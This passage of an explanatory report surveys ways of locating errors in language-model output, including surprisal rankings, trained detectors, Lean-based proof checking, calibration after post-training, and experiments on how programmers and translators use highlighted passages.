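For Llama, the threshold is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%, so more than half of the flagged steps would have to be wrong. Across models and instructions, it ranged from 20% to 81%. A person who checks a sound step usually loses only some time, so a list with many false alarms may be good enough for a reviewer even if it is too poor for automatic correction.

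### A detector trained on marked errors

Detectors do better when they are trained on examples of errors. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes TokenHD, a detector built on small Qwen3 models. Four other models marked the wrong passages in solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers combined the marks, giving more weight to the more reliable models. After training on about 49,000 solutions, the detector takes a problem and its finished solution and gives each token a probability of being wrong.

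GPT-5 and o3 marked the errors in the test solutions. The largest detector, an 8-billion-parameter model, ranked tokens within solutions that contained an error with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on four mathematics benchmarks.

The researchers also compared TokenHD with process reward models. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Detector | MATH500 | OlympiadBench mathematics |
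|---|---|---|
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Process reward model, 72 billion | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Process reward model, 7 billion | 0.26 | 0.18 |

This comparison is unfair to the process reward models. They give one grade per step, and the researchers assigned that grade to every token in the step, but the test labels mark only the shortest passage that contains the error. Suppose 10 of a step's 40 tokens are wrong. A model that flagged only that step would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, for an F1 score of 0.40, even though a reviewer who reads whole steps would not need a more precise flag.

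Marking errors exactly may not matter much for correcting them either. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini only that its solution was wrong, it found the right answer within three attempts in 16.9% of cases. It did so in 19.1% of cases when they marked the suspect paragraphs, 19.9% when they marked TokenHD's suspect words and 20.3% when they marked the true errors. Human reviewers might benefit more from exact marks, but the researchers didn't test that.

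TokenHD's performance depends on which model wrote the solution. On MATH500, its F1 score was 0.65 for GPT-4o-mini's solutions but only 0.41 for Gemini 2.0 Flash's, and adding Gemini's solutions to a broader training set raised the Gemini score only to 0.42. Before using the detector on proofs from a newer model, a team should test it on some of that model's errors. Most of the benchmark problems have a definite final answer, which makes them easier to label than long proofs.

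### Checking each step with another model

Another option is to have a capable model read the proof and look for the first error. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 350 olympiad-style proofs by GPT-4o, in which experts had marked the first wrong step, if there was one. GPT-5.4 judged 72.3% of them correctly, either accepting a valid proof or identifying the first wrong step in a flawed one. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so for 53.7%.

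FaithSieve adds structure to this reading, and it uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It works in five stages:

1. Divide each step into smaller moves, and record what is known and what remains to be proved before and after each move.
2. Have a model rate how suspicious each move is. Select the earliest move with a rating above 0.6, along with a few moves before it.
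3. Write out what each selected move claims, and translate the claim into Lean.
4. Check that the translation has the same meaning as the original claim, then try to prove or refute it.
5. Report the earliest step with reliable evidence against it.

In the example about 12, the claim in step 2 is "if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n". Lean can refute it with n = 6. Checking only the conclusion would show that something was wrong, but not which step was wrong.

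Unlike the rankings discussed so far, the second stage starts with the earliest suspicious move, even if a later one has a higher rating. A tool that ranked proof steps by surprisal could use the same rule, since a high score on step 4 may only result from step 2.

| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Right verdict and right step | Right verdict on whether the proof is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the proof directly | 72.3% | 88.3% |
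| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% | 93.7% |
| FaithSieve without the smaller moves | 60.9% | 72.3% |
| FaithSieve with a looser check on translations | 70.9% | 86.3% |

The gap between the two columns is the number of proofs that a method correctly marked as flawed but for which it picked the wrong step. This happened in 56 of the 350 proofs for direct reading and 43 for the full system, so locating the error is still harder than detecting it.

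The last row shows a risk of using Lean as evidence. When Wang and colleagues let more doubtful translations through, the system did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 reading the proof without Lean. If the translation of step 2 had replaced 12 with a prime number, for example, Lean would have proved the claim, giving the system false evidence that the faulty step was sound.

Research-level proofs are harder, and there is little evidence on them. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 proofs from First Proof, a challenge based on research problems. Experts had judged 11 of them valid and 10 flawed. Sun's system tries to write out each step in full, and it must give a proof or a precise source for every outside theorem the step uses. It marks a step as verified, as flawed if it can point to a specific error, or as open if it can neither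 verify the step nor point to an error.

This requirement would expose the error about 12, because the system would have to justify step 2 by citing the rule for primes and confirming that 12 is prime.

The system rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. GPT-5.4, judging each proof as a whole, was right on about 8 in each group, averaged over three runs. A much simpler method, in which a model read the proof one sentence at a time, was right on 9 in each group. Both step-by-step methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The system caught one more flawed proof than the simpler method, which could easily be chance.

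Of the two, a reviewer may still prefer Sun's system, because accepting a flawed proof is usually worse than sending a valid one to an expert. All three of the system's wrong rejections involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one, the proof treated a group as linear, which is customary in that field but doesn't follow from the general definition. A specialist could settle such a question quickly, and the open steps and list of outside theorems would be a much more useful starting point than a list of improbable words.

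A model's results on a public test set may also be a poor guide to how well it would judge new proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or significant gaps, but Sun suspects that its training data may have included online discussion of them.

None of these studies compares entropy with a second model's reading on the same proofs. But entropy was about as accurate as guessing on hard problems, while a model that read olympiad-style proofs usually found the exact wrong step. A reviewer with access to a strong model should probably have it read the proof before looking at token probabilities.

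### What people check when Lean checks the steps

If an entire proof is written in Lean, nobody has to look for the first wrong step, because a small program called the kernel checks every deduction and rejects the proof if one fails. Surprisal has no role in this part of the review, since a step with very high surprisal is still correct if the kernel accepts it.

The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude and released on November 20, 2026. It has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

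They checked four things:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Computers can do almost all the work for the last three. The first needs people who understand both Lean and number theory, because a computer can confirm that two formal statements match but not that either one expresses what people meant.

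In this case, experts had already done that work. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, to make the comparison easy to inspect. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement.

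A formal proof can also mislead a reader who looks only at its final line. The author could add an axiom that assumes the result, or alter a library definition so that familiar words mean something else. Sutherland (2026) reports checks for both in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies. One independent checker went through the full proof in about 28 minutes.

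Most proofs won't start from a statement that experts have already vetted. If a model writes a new theorem together with fifty new definitions, people have to read all of them, because an error in any one could change what the theorem means. Sun also argues that Lean's dependence on libraries maintained by people limits its use in advanced mathematics. The code for the Riemann proof includes everything it needed beyond Mathlib, which suggests that this limit is weakening. But the more definitions a model adds, the more text people may have to check for meaning.

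### Could surprisal find a mistranslated statement?

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model translates "every" as ∃ ("there is") instead of ∀ ("for all"). The formal statement then means that some even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and Lean will accept a proof that is little more than 4 = 2 + 2.

A scoring model might catch this if its input included the English sentence. Given "every even number", the model should assign ∀ a high probability, so ∃ would stand out in an otherwise predictable line. Xiao and colleagues' comparison for hospital summaries could also be adapted to measure how much the English text changes the probability of each formal symbol.

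None of the studies described here tests surprisal on mistranslated statements. The closest evidence comes from FaithSieve, where a model compares each claim with its Lean translation and grades the match from 0 to 1:

match = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

If the translation about 12 used a prime instead, it might get 0.5 for its premises, 0.5 for its conclusion and 0.2 for its overall meaning. The match would then be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the system should reject the translation. Accuracy dropped when Wang and colleagues loosened this check, which suggests that mistranslations are common enough to matter but doesn't show whether token probabilities could find them.

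Some mistranslations into Lean would probably have low surprisal. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 instead of 2. If a model declares a variable as a natural number when the author meant an integer, the meaning of every later minus sign can change, even though each one is what a reader would expect. Only the token in the declaration might look unusual, and natural numbers are a common choice there.

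Disagreement between translations may be more promising. A tool could have several models translate the same English statement into Lean, then search for a proof that the versions are equivalent. A proof would show that they agree even if they are written differently, which avoids much of the noise that affects comparisons of ordinary text. If the tool found no proof, a person would have reason to check the translations, though they might still be equivalent. If the models all made the same mistake, their translations could agree and still be wrong.

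Reviewers can also narrow the search once Lean accepts a proof. The formal statement is then true, so they can rule out any mistranslation that would have made it false. The statement could still be weaker than intended, either because its conclusion is too weak or because it has an extra premise. In the extreme case, the premises contradict each other and the theorem applies to nothing. Reviewers can check for these faults by trying the definitions on familiar examples and using Lean to look for a case that satisfies every premise.

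## How often is the model wrong where it is confident?

In reports, code and proofs, surprisal missed errors to which the model had given a high probability. Counting these confident errors as a share of the unflagged spans can leave a very different impression from counting them as a share of all errors. Suppose a report contains 1,000 spans and a tool flags the 100 most suspect, 30 of which are wrong. If the other 900 spans contain 45 errors, then 5% of the unflagged spans are wrong, but those errors make up 60% of the report's 75 errors.

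Most of the errors can be in the confident text even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gave the flagged spans a 70% chance of being correct and the others 95%, about 30% of the flagged spans and 5% of the others would be wrong. The confident text would still contain most of the errors because there is nine times as much of it. Poor calibration adds a further problem, since the reviewer can't tell from the scores how many errors to expect in the confident text.

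### Why pretraining favours calibration

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, which lowers the average surprisal of the tokens that actually follow. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model's probabilities tend to be calibrated.

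Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% to continuations that occur only 60% of the time. Its average surprisal is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 2.32 = 1.12 bits. Lowering the probability to 60% would cut the average to 0.97 bits. Training should make such a simple correction, so large gaps of this kind shouldn't last.

Kalai and colleagues prove a limited version of this. They compare how often a model produces responses above a certain probability with how often those responses appear in real text. The gap equals the slope of the training loss as those probabilities are scaled, so it is zero when scaling them up or down can't lower the loss any further. The proof covers only one threshold, and full calibration requires a match at every level of probability.

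Experiments support the broader claim. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They counted a model as calibrated if, for example, on questions where 70% of the samples gave the same answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The small models got more questions wrong, but their answers to the same question also varied more.

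### How later training distorts the probabilities

Companies then train base models to follow instructions and give useful answers, which can make the models' probabilities match their accuracy less closely. OpenAI's 2023 calibration charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show an early example. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but they no longer did after reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward.

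*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six open models. It compared each base model with its chat version on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
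| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Most of the loss of calibration came from the training itself, and a smaller part from the chat format.

The chat models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when a user supplied it. The difference averaged 16 percentage points with one way of asking. A reviewer who wants a model to rate the claims in its own report could therefore paste them into a user message. This should make the ratings less inflated, but if they all fell by the same amount, their order wouldn't change.

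Training that rewards correct answers probably explains part of the distortion. Suppose a model gives 1869 a probability of 60% and 1867 a probability of 40%, and on questions like this its likelier answer is right 60% of the time and the other is right 40% of the time. If it draws its answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always gives the likelier answer. The model therefore gets the most reward by raising the probability of the likelier answer to 100%. That answer's surprisal then falls to zero, even in the 40% of cases where it is wrong.

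Kalai and colleagues blame confident errors on the way benchmarks score answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark each answer as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 on average, while "I don't know" would score 0. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that training improves what people measure, and that they generally don't measure calibration.

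In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. On problems from a 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The average excess of confidence over accuracy, counted only where confidence was too high, grew from 0.312 to 0.362. A narrower range of confidence may mean that trivial differences decide more of a ranking, though it doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse.

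The paper's further claim that the reward is highest only when one answer has all the probability is too strong, because a mixture of several correct answers would earn just as much. But the reward does nothing to preserve the alternatives during training.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning is the only cause. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained only to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between pairs of answers made calibration much worse. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that imitation alone caused overconfidence on MMLU. The first study measured agreement between sampled answers, while the second measured multiple-choice probabilities.

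Developers can avoid some of the damage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) added a reward for samples that agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong. Compared with the starting models, this cut calibration error by up to 57% and also improved the ranking, raising AUROC by up to 12%. But reviewers have to use whatever model wrote the report, and most leading services no longer return the probabilities needed to check its calibration.

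Token probabilities may also be poor estimates of how likely something is in the world. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" ten times out of ten, with a probability close to 100%. That probability accurately predicted the model's next word, but a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads.

### What rescaling can repair

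The Platt scaling that Gros and Devanbu used on code corrects a score's numbers but leaves the ranking as it was.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores for the candidate tokens by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This never changes how the candidates at one position rank by probability, but it can change how the positions in a report rank by surprisal.

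| Position | Probabilities of the candidates | Chosen token before | Chosen token at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | one at 0.55, nine at 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Position A looks more suspect than position B before the temperature change but less suspect after it, so changing the temperature can improve the ranking as well as the calibration. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that a well-chosen temperature improved both ranking and calibration in short-answer tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

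The gain depends on the model's probabilities reflecting some doubt. If the model gives one year a probability of 0.999 and a single rival 0.001, a temperature of 2 lowers the first year's probability to 0.97, whether that year is right or wrong.

### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model may be confidently wrong because it never learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a stranger case, in which the model can give the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. Their prompts partly encouraged mistakes, and one contained deliberate misspellings and described a student who only needed to pass a test. In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) used 56 prompts that were more ordinary, such as requests for help and instructions to be accurate.

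The follow-up identified these errors in four steps:

1. Ask a plain trivia question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. Count the model as knowing the answer if all six replies match the reference.
2. Ask the same question in one of the other prompts, and keep the cases where the reply is now wrong.
3. Measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the reply's first token, the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and semantic entropy.
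4. Take equal numbers of right and wrong replies and find the threshold that separates them best. Count a wrong reply as certain if it falls on the confident side.

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. When the prompt included an instruction to give truthful and accurate responses, the model's answer was "Arctic fox".

The model was certain in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model, question set and measure. The table shows the figures for two versions of Mistral 7B.

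| Model and questions | First-token probability | Gap between top two tokens | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 18% | 18% | 11% |
| Base, Natural Questions | 40% | 42% | 20% |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 29% | 27% | 31% |

Semantic entropy left fewer confident errors than token probability did in the base model, but not in the chat model. The thresholds differ between the two versions, which makes the chat model look better than it was. In the earlier study, about 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 under one prompt. About 20% of the chat model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

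The range of 9% to 43% leaves out questions the model never answered correctly, so it isn't the share of all errors that are confident. Out of every 1,000 Natural Questions items, the base Mistral model answered 311 correctly all six times and 642 incorrectly all six times. With ordinary prompts, it got about 28 of the 311 wrong, and about 11 of those wrong answers were certain by first-token probability.

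These errors may also be easier to catch than their name suggests, because by definition the model answers the plain question correctly. A tool that turned each claim into a short question and asked it separately might therefore expose many of them. Changing the wording could also help. Of the high-certainty errors Llama made on Natural Questions under either of two kinds of prompt, 26% occurred under both. That is well above the 5% for random sets of errors, but most of the errors still occurred with only one of the two wordings.

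The tests used replies of at most five tokens from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They show that confident errors of this kind exist, but they don't reliably indicate how common such errors are in a long report by a current model.

### A count from manuscript transcription

Errors are easier to count in transcription, because each token has only one right answer. Sarawgi, Garces Arias and Zotter (2025), in *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage*, trained a model to read old Nepali manuscripts. They flagged a token if the second most likely option had more than 0.034 times the probability of the most likely one, because this threshold gave the best balance of precision and recall.

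The model made 941 token errors, and the flag caught 236 of them, or 25%. In the other 705, the model strongly favored its first choice, giving the second at most 3.4% as much probability. The flag's precision was 36%, which implies that it also marked about 410 correct tokens.

Many of the mistakes were systematic. For example, the model often confused the letters for "ya" and "pa", which look alike in handwriting. In 127 of the 236 errors that the flag caught, the right token was among the top three candidates, so a reviewer could often have corrected the error with one click. The results show that confident errors can outnumber doubtful ones three to one even when wording plays no part, though this was a small, specialised model and the rate may be quite different for chatbots.

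### Why wrong text can have low surprisal

Some errors come from the training data. Pretraining calibrates a model to what people write, and some of what people write is false. If nine out of ten documents about an obscure canal repeat the wrong opening date, a well-calibrated base model should give that date a probability of about 90%, or 0.15 bits of surprisal. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training data, although later training reduces some common misconceptions.

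Missing knowledge should be easier to detect. No pattern connects a person's name to a birthday, so if the date is rare or absent in a base model's training data, the model has to spread its probability over many days. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. Resampling would expose that error, but probably not a false date that appears repeatedly in the training data.

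An early error can also make later errors predictable. Suppose a report wrongly states that the Suez Canal opened in 1867, "two years before workers finished the first railway across the United States". The canal actually opened in 1869, the same year workers finished the railway. Once "1867" is in the text, "two" follows by correct subtraction, so it may have very low surprisal. Simhi and colleagues note that earlier researchers called this snowballing. It harms a review less than a misconception does, because a reviewer who catches the first date can search for the claims that depend on it.

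Third, a model that reasons before it answers may show its doubt only in the reasoning. Suppose it gives 1869 a probability of 50% and 1867 a probability of 25% while reasoning, and the software happens to draw 1867. The surprisal at that point is 2 bits. When the model writes the report, its reasoning already contains "so it opened in 1867", so it might give that year a probability of 99%, which is a surprisal of only 0.01 bits. A reviewer who can't see the probabilities from the reasoning then sees no sign of doubt.

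This is a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured surprisal separately in the reasoning and the final text. The closest evidence is from Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that reasoning before answering made models poorly calibrated on mathematics problems. They attribute this to the model being unable to predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned were underconfident on school problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one.

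So answers can still differ when the software resamples the reasoning as well as the answer. If the hypothesis is right, keeping the original reasoning and resampling only the final text would mostly produce the same answer.

### Does a second model make the same mistakes?

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes using a second model's surprisal to catch a model's confident errors. This works only if the second model doesn't make the same errors. Studies seem to report conflicting rates of shared errors, partly because they use different denominators.

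Suppose the writing model gets 100 questions wrong. On those questions, a second model gives the right answer 70 times, the same wrong answer 18 times and a different wrong answer 12 times. The second model also gets 20 other questions wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both models are wrong | 18 / 30 | 60% |
| Share of the writing model's errors that the second model repeats | 18 / 100 | 18% |
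| Same wrong answer, among questions that either model got wrong | 18 / 120 | 15% |

The reviewer needs the 18% figure, because the second model would give a different answer in the other 82 cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports figures like the one in the top row, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure like the one in the bottom row.

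*Correlated Errors* found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. On one benchmark, random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time, while those of two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Reviewers would naturally choose the most accurate checker available, but when it is wrong, it may be more likely to repeat the error it was meant to catch.

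*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) is more encouraging and more relevant to reviewers. It tested questions that Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly answered with the same wrong answer, an error that SpanUQ and ordinary resampling miss. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But Llama is five times larger than Qwen, and a smaller checker might be able to answer fewer of the questions correctly. *HACK* also found little overlap between the questions that different models got wrong despite being able to answer them correctly.

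There is little evidence on stronger models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some wrong answers and were confident in them, but with only 12 such questions, the result could be due to chance. Some of these answers may also be correct. On one question, every model chose D but the official answer was B, so the answer key could be wrong.

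*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of this may come from forecasting itself, because two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance will always miss by the same amount in the same direction, even if they share no sources. The result is a reason for caution about predictions in a report, but it is weaker evidence about dates and names.

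For detecting wrong answers, a copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a different model. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a small model with copies that stored its numbers less precisely. Disagreement between them added little to the model's own entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.68 for detecting wrong answers. With the least precise copy, the AUROC of one disagreement measure fell to 0.41, worse than guessing, because that copy disagreed most when the original was confident.

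A capable model from another developer therefore seems worth using. The Qwen and Llama evidence suggests it could expose most errors that resampling can't. That estimate comes from models released in 2024, and it may be too optimistic for today's leading models if accurate models share more of their mistakes.

### The ceiling on recall

If people read only the flagged passages, the share of all errors they find is

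recall = (share of errors flagged) × (share of flagged errors the reviewer recognises)

The second factor can't exceed 1, so recall can't exceed the share of errors flagged. The table applies this limit to four results, assuming 100 errors in each.

| Score and material | Errors flagged | Found by a reviewer who recognises 80% | Found by a perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of top two tokens, Nepali manuscripts | 25 | 20 | 25 |
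| Surprisal, names and dates in Llama's long answers | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| SpanUQ, claims by Qwen3-14B | 55 | 44 | 55 |
| LoRA probe, names and dates in Llama's long answers | 72 | 58 | 72 |

The rows don't compare the methods fairly, because the materials and the amounts of flagged text differ. But in every row, perfect reading of the flagged text adds less than one might hope. With surprisal, a reviewer who went from recognising 80% of flagged errors to recognising all of them would find 6 more, but would still miss 70 in unchecked text, plus any omissions.

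Adding a second model can increase the number of errors that reviewers are able to find. If the second model flagged half of the 70 errors that surprisal missed, a perfect reviewer could find 65 of the 100. If it flagged only a fifth of them because the two models shared many mistakes, the reviewer could find 44. Lowering the surprisal threshold also lets reviewers find more errors, but it gives them more to read, and once the tool flags everything, the ranking saves no time.

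The ceiling is easy to overlook because reviewers read only the flagged spans, which give no sign of the errors elsewhere. In the report with 1,000 spans, a reviewer who read all 100 flagged spans and corrected all 30 errors in them would have done the assigned work perfectly, but the report would still contain 45 errors.

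## What do reviewers do when passages are highlighted?

The recall estimates in the previous section assume that a reviewer recognises 80% of the errors in flagged passages, and they exclude any errors found elsewhere. How many errors reviewers find in either place depends on how they respond to the highlighting. Researchers have observed programmers, translators and members of the public working with highlighted passages. In the two studies that allow an estimate, people recognised about 60% to 75% of the errors they looked at, so 80% was optimistic.

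### Highlights on improbable code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of highlighting by token probability. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short, faulty programs that Codex had written in 2022. They could run tests and had ten minutes per program.

Each programmer saw three programs. One had no highlights, and another had highlights on the tokens to which Codex assigned the lowest probabilities. In the third, the highlights came from an "edit model", which was a simple count. Six other programmers had already corrected each program, and the tool highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed.

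| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens that others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Programmers who ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit. Programmers took about 10% less time with the edit model's highlights than with improbable tokens highlighted, and the difference might have been larger without the ten-minute limit. The edit model's highlights saved less time when compared with no highlights, and that difference was not quite statistically significant. The share of tests passed didn't differ significantly between conditions, but with only 30 attempts per condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 12 percentage points.

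The programmers were selective about which highlighted tokens they changed. They left 77% of the improbable tokens alone without highlighting and 74% with it. For the tokens that others had edited, highlighting lowered the share left alone from 54% to 35%. People seem to look at a highlighted token and change it only if they see something wrong with it, so false alarms did little damage to the code.

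The probability highlights did take up participants' attention, though. The highlighted tokens included correct keywords such as "class", "if" and "return". One program added a stray "0" to every output, and deleting it was enough to pass the tests. The edit model highlighted only that "0", while the probability highlights fell on correct code. One participant saw so many probability highlights that they ignored them as noise.

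The comparison puts token probability at some disadvantage. Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted both kinds of highlight to cover about the same amount of text, so they had to mark every token with a probability below 0.694, or a surprisal above just 0.53 bits. Codex had given many of these tokens a probability above 0.5. A lower probability threshold would have distracted people less. But token probability also ranked lines of code worse than every other method in Gros and Devanbu's tests, so the threshold is probably not the main problem.

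The edit model learned from people correcting the same three programs, an advantage that no real tool would have. A general version could learn from the changes programmers make to suggested code every day. It would still miss the faults that programmers usually overlook, since nobody would have edited them.

### Why better highlights helped translators so little

If poor highlights were the whole problem, accurate ones should solve it. *QE4PE* tested this by comparing automatic highlights with highlights made by people. In the main experiment, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Each language had three translators without highlights and three with each of the following kinds:

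- **Human-made:** words that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- **Uncertainty:** words whose log probability varied most when the translation model ran ten times with random parts of its network switched off.
- **Trained detector:** words that a separate model, trained on errors marked by people, predicted to be wrong.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the translations, for example by deleting a "no" or replacing an acronym with a wrong one. Other translators then graded a sample of the corrected text.

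| | No highlights | Human-made | Uncertainty | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 65% | 100% | 62% |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors left per translator, Italian | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
| Major errors left per translator, Dutch | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |

The second row is the best evidence in these studies that highlights help people catch errors. All three kinds of highlights raised the share of planted errors that translators corrected by 16 to 19 percentage points, and the automatic ones did nearly as well as the human-made ones. But the test was small, with 13 errors and six translators per condition.

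The uncertainty highlights marked every planted error, but translators corrected only 60% of these errors. Some of the rest may have needed specialist knowledge. For instance, nobody working without highlights corrected any of the three wrong acronyms in one of the medical texts, and highlights raised the correction rate for these acronyms to at most 58%.

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because people wrote the planted errors. The translation model had not generated those words, so it probably assigned many of them a low probability. Errors that the model made itself would be harder to detect this way.

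The last two rows, which include the model's own errors, show no consistent benefit. Human-made highlights were associated with far fewer major errors in Italian but more in Dutch, while uncertainty highlights showed the opposite pattern. Each group had only three translators, so one unusually careful or careless person could account for much of the difference.

Accurate highlights may have helped so little because these professional translators read every sentence anyway. The different kinds of highlight overlapped by only 15% to 39%, but the translators' edits agreed on 73% of the characters they changed. So a highlight often marked something the translator would have corrected without it.

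Accurate highlights also produced false alarms. Translators changed only 37% of the characters under human-made highlights in Italian and 26% in Dutch, partly because some corrections alter only a few letters of a marked word, and partly because translators can disagree with their colleagues about what needs changing. Each highlight also took time to consider. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly than they did later without them, some at half the speed. On social media posts, where fixes were simpler, the same proportion worked faster with highlights.

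Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results on the planted errors suggest they were wrong, so reviewers' opinions of a tool may be a poor measure of its value.

### Trust in coloured answers

Opinions can also be too favourable. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 208 people rated different ways of showing how well an answer matched its source. In the first, 104 IBM employees saw a short text about Beyoncé's films and an answer that the researchers had written to be about half wrong. The display coloured each part of the answer on a scale from red (false) to green (true), coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numbers.

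Participants preferred the version that coloured every phrase and rated it easier to check than plain text. Seeing the scores also made them trust the system more, even though half of the answer was wrong. That extra trust may be justified, because a system that accurately marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But the researchers had set the scores by hand, so the colours were accurate by design, and participants rated the displays instead of searching for errors.

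With real scores, colouring every phrase could make readers more likely to miss errors. Green marks a phrase as trustworthy, where no colour would leave readers to judge for themselves, and the model's confident errors would usually be green.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured what people did with imperfect scores in a larger experiment. The 192 participants, who had degrees but no medical jobs, were given eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering yes or no themselves.

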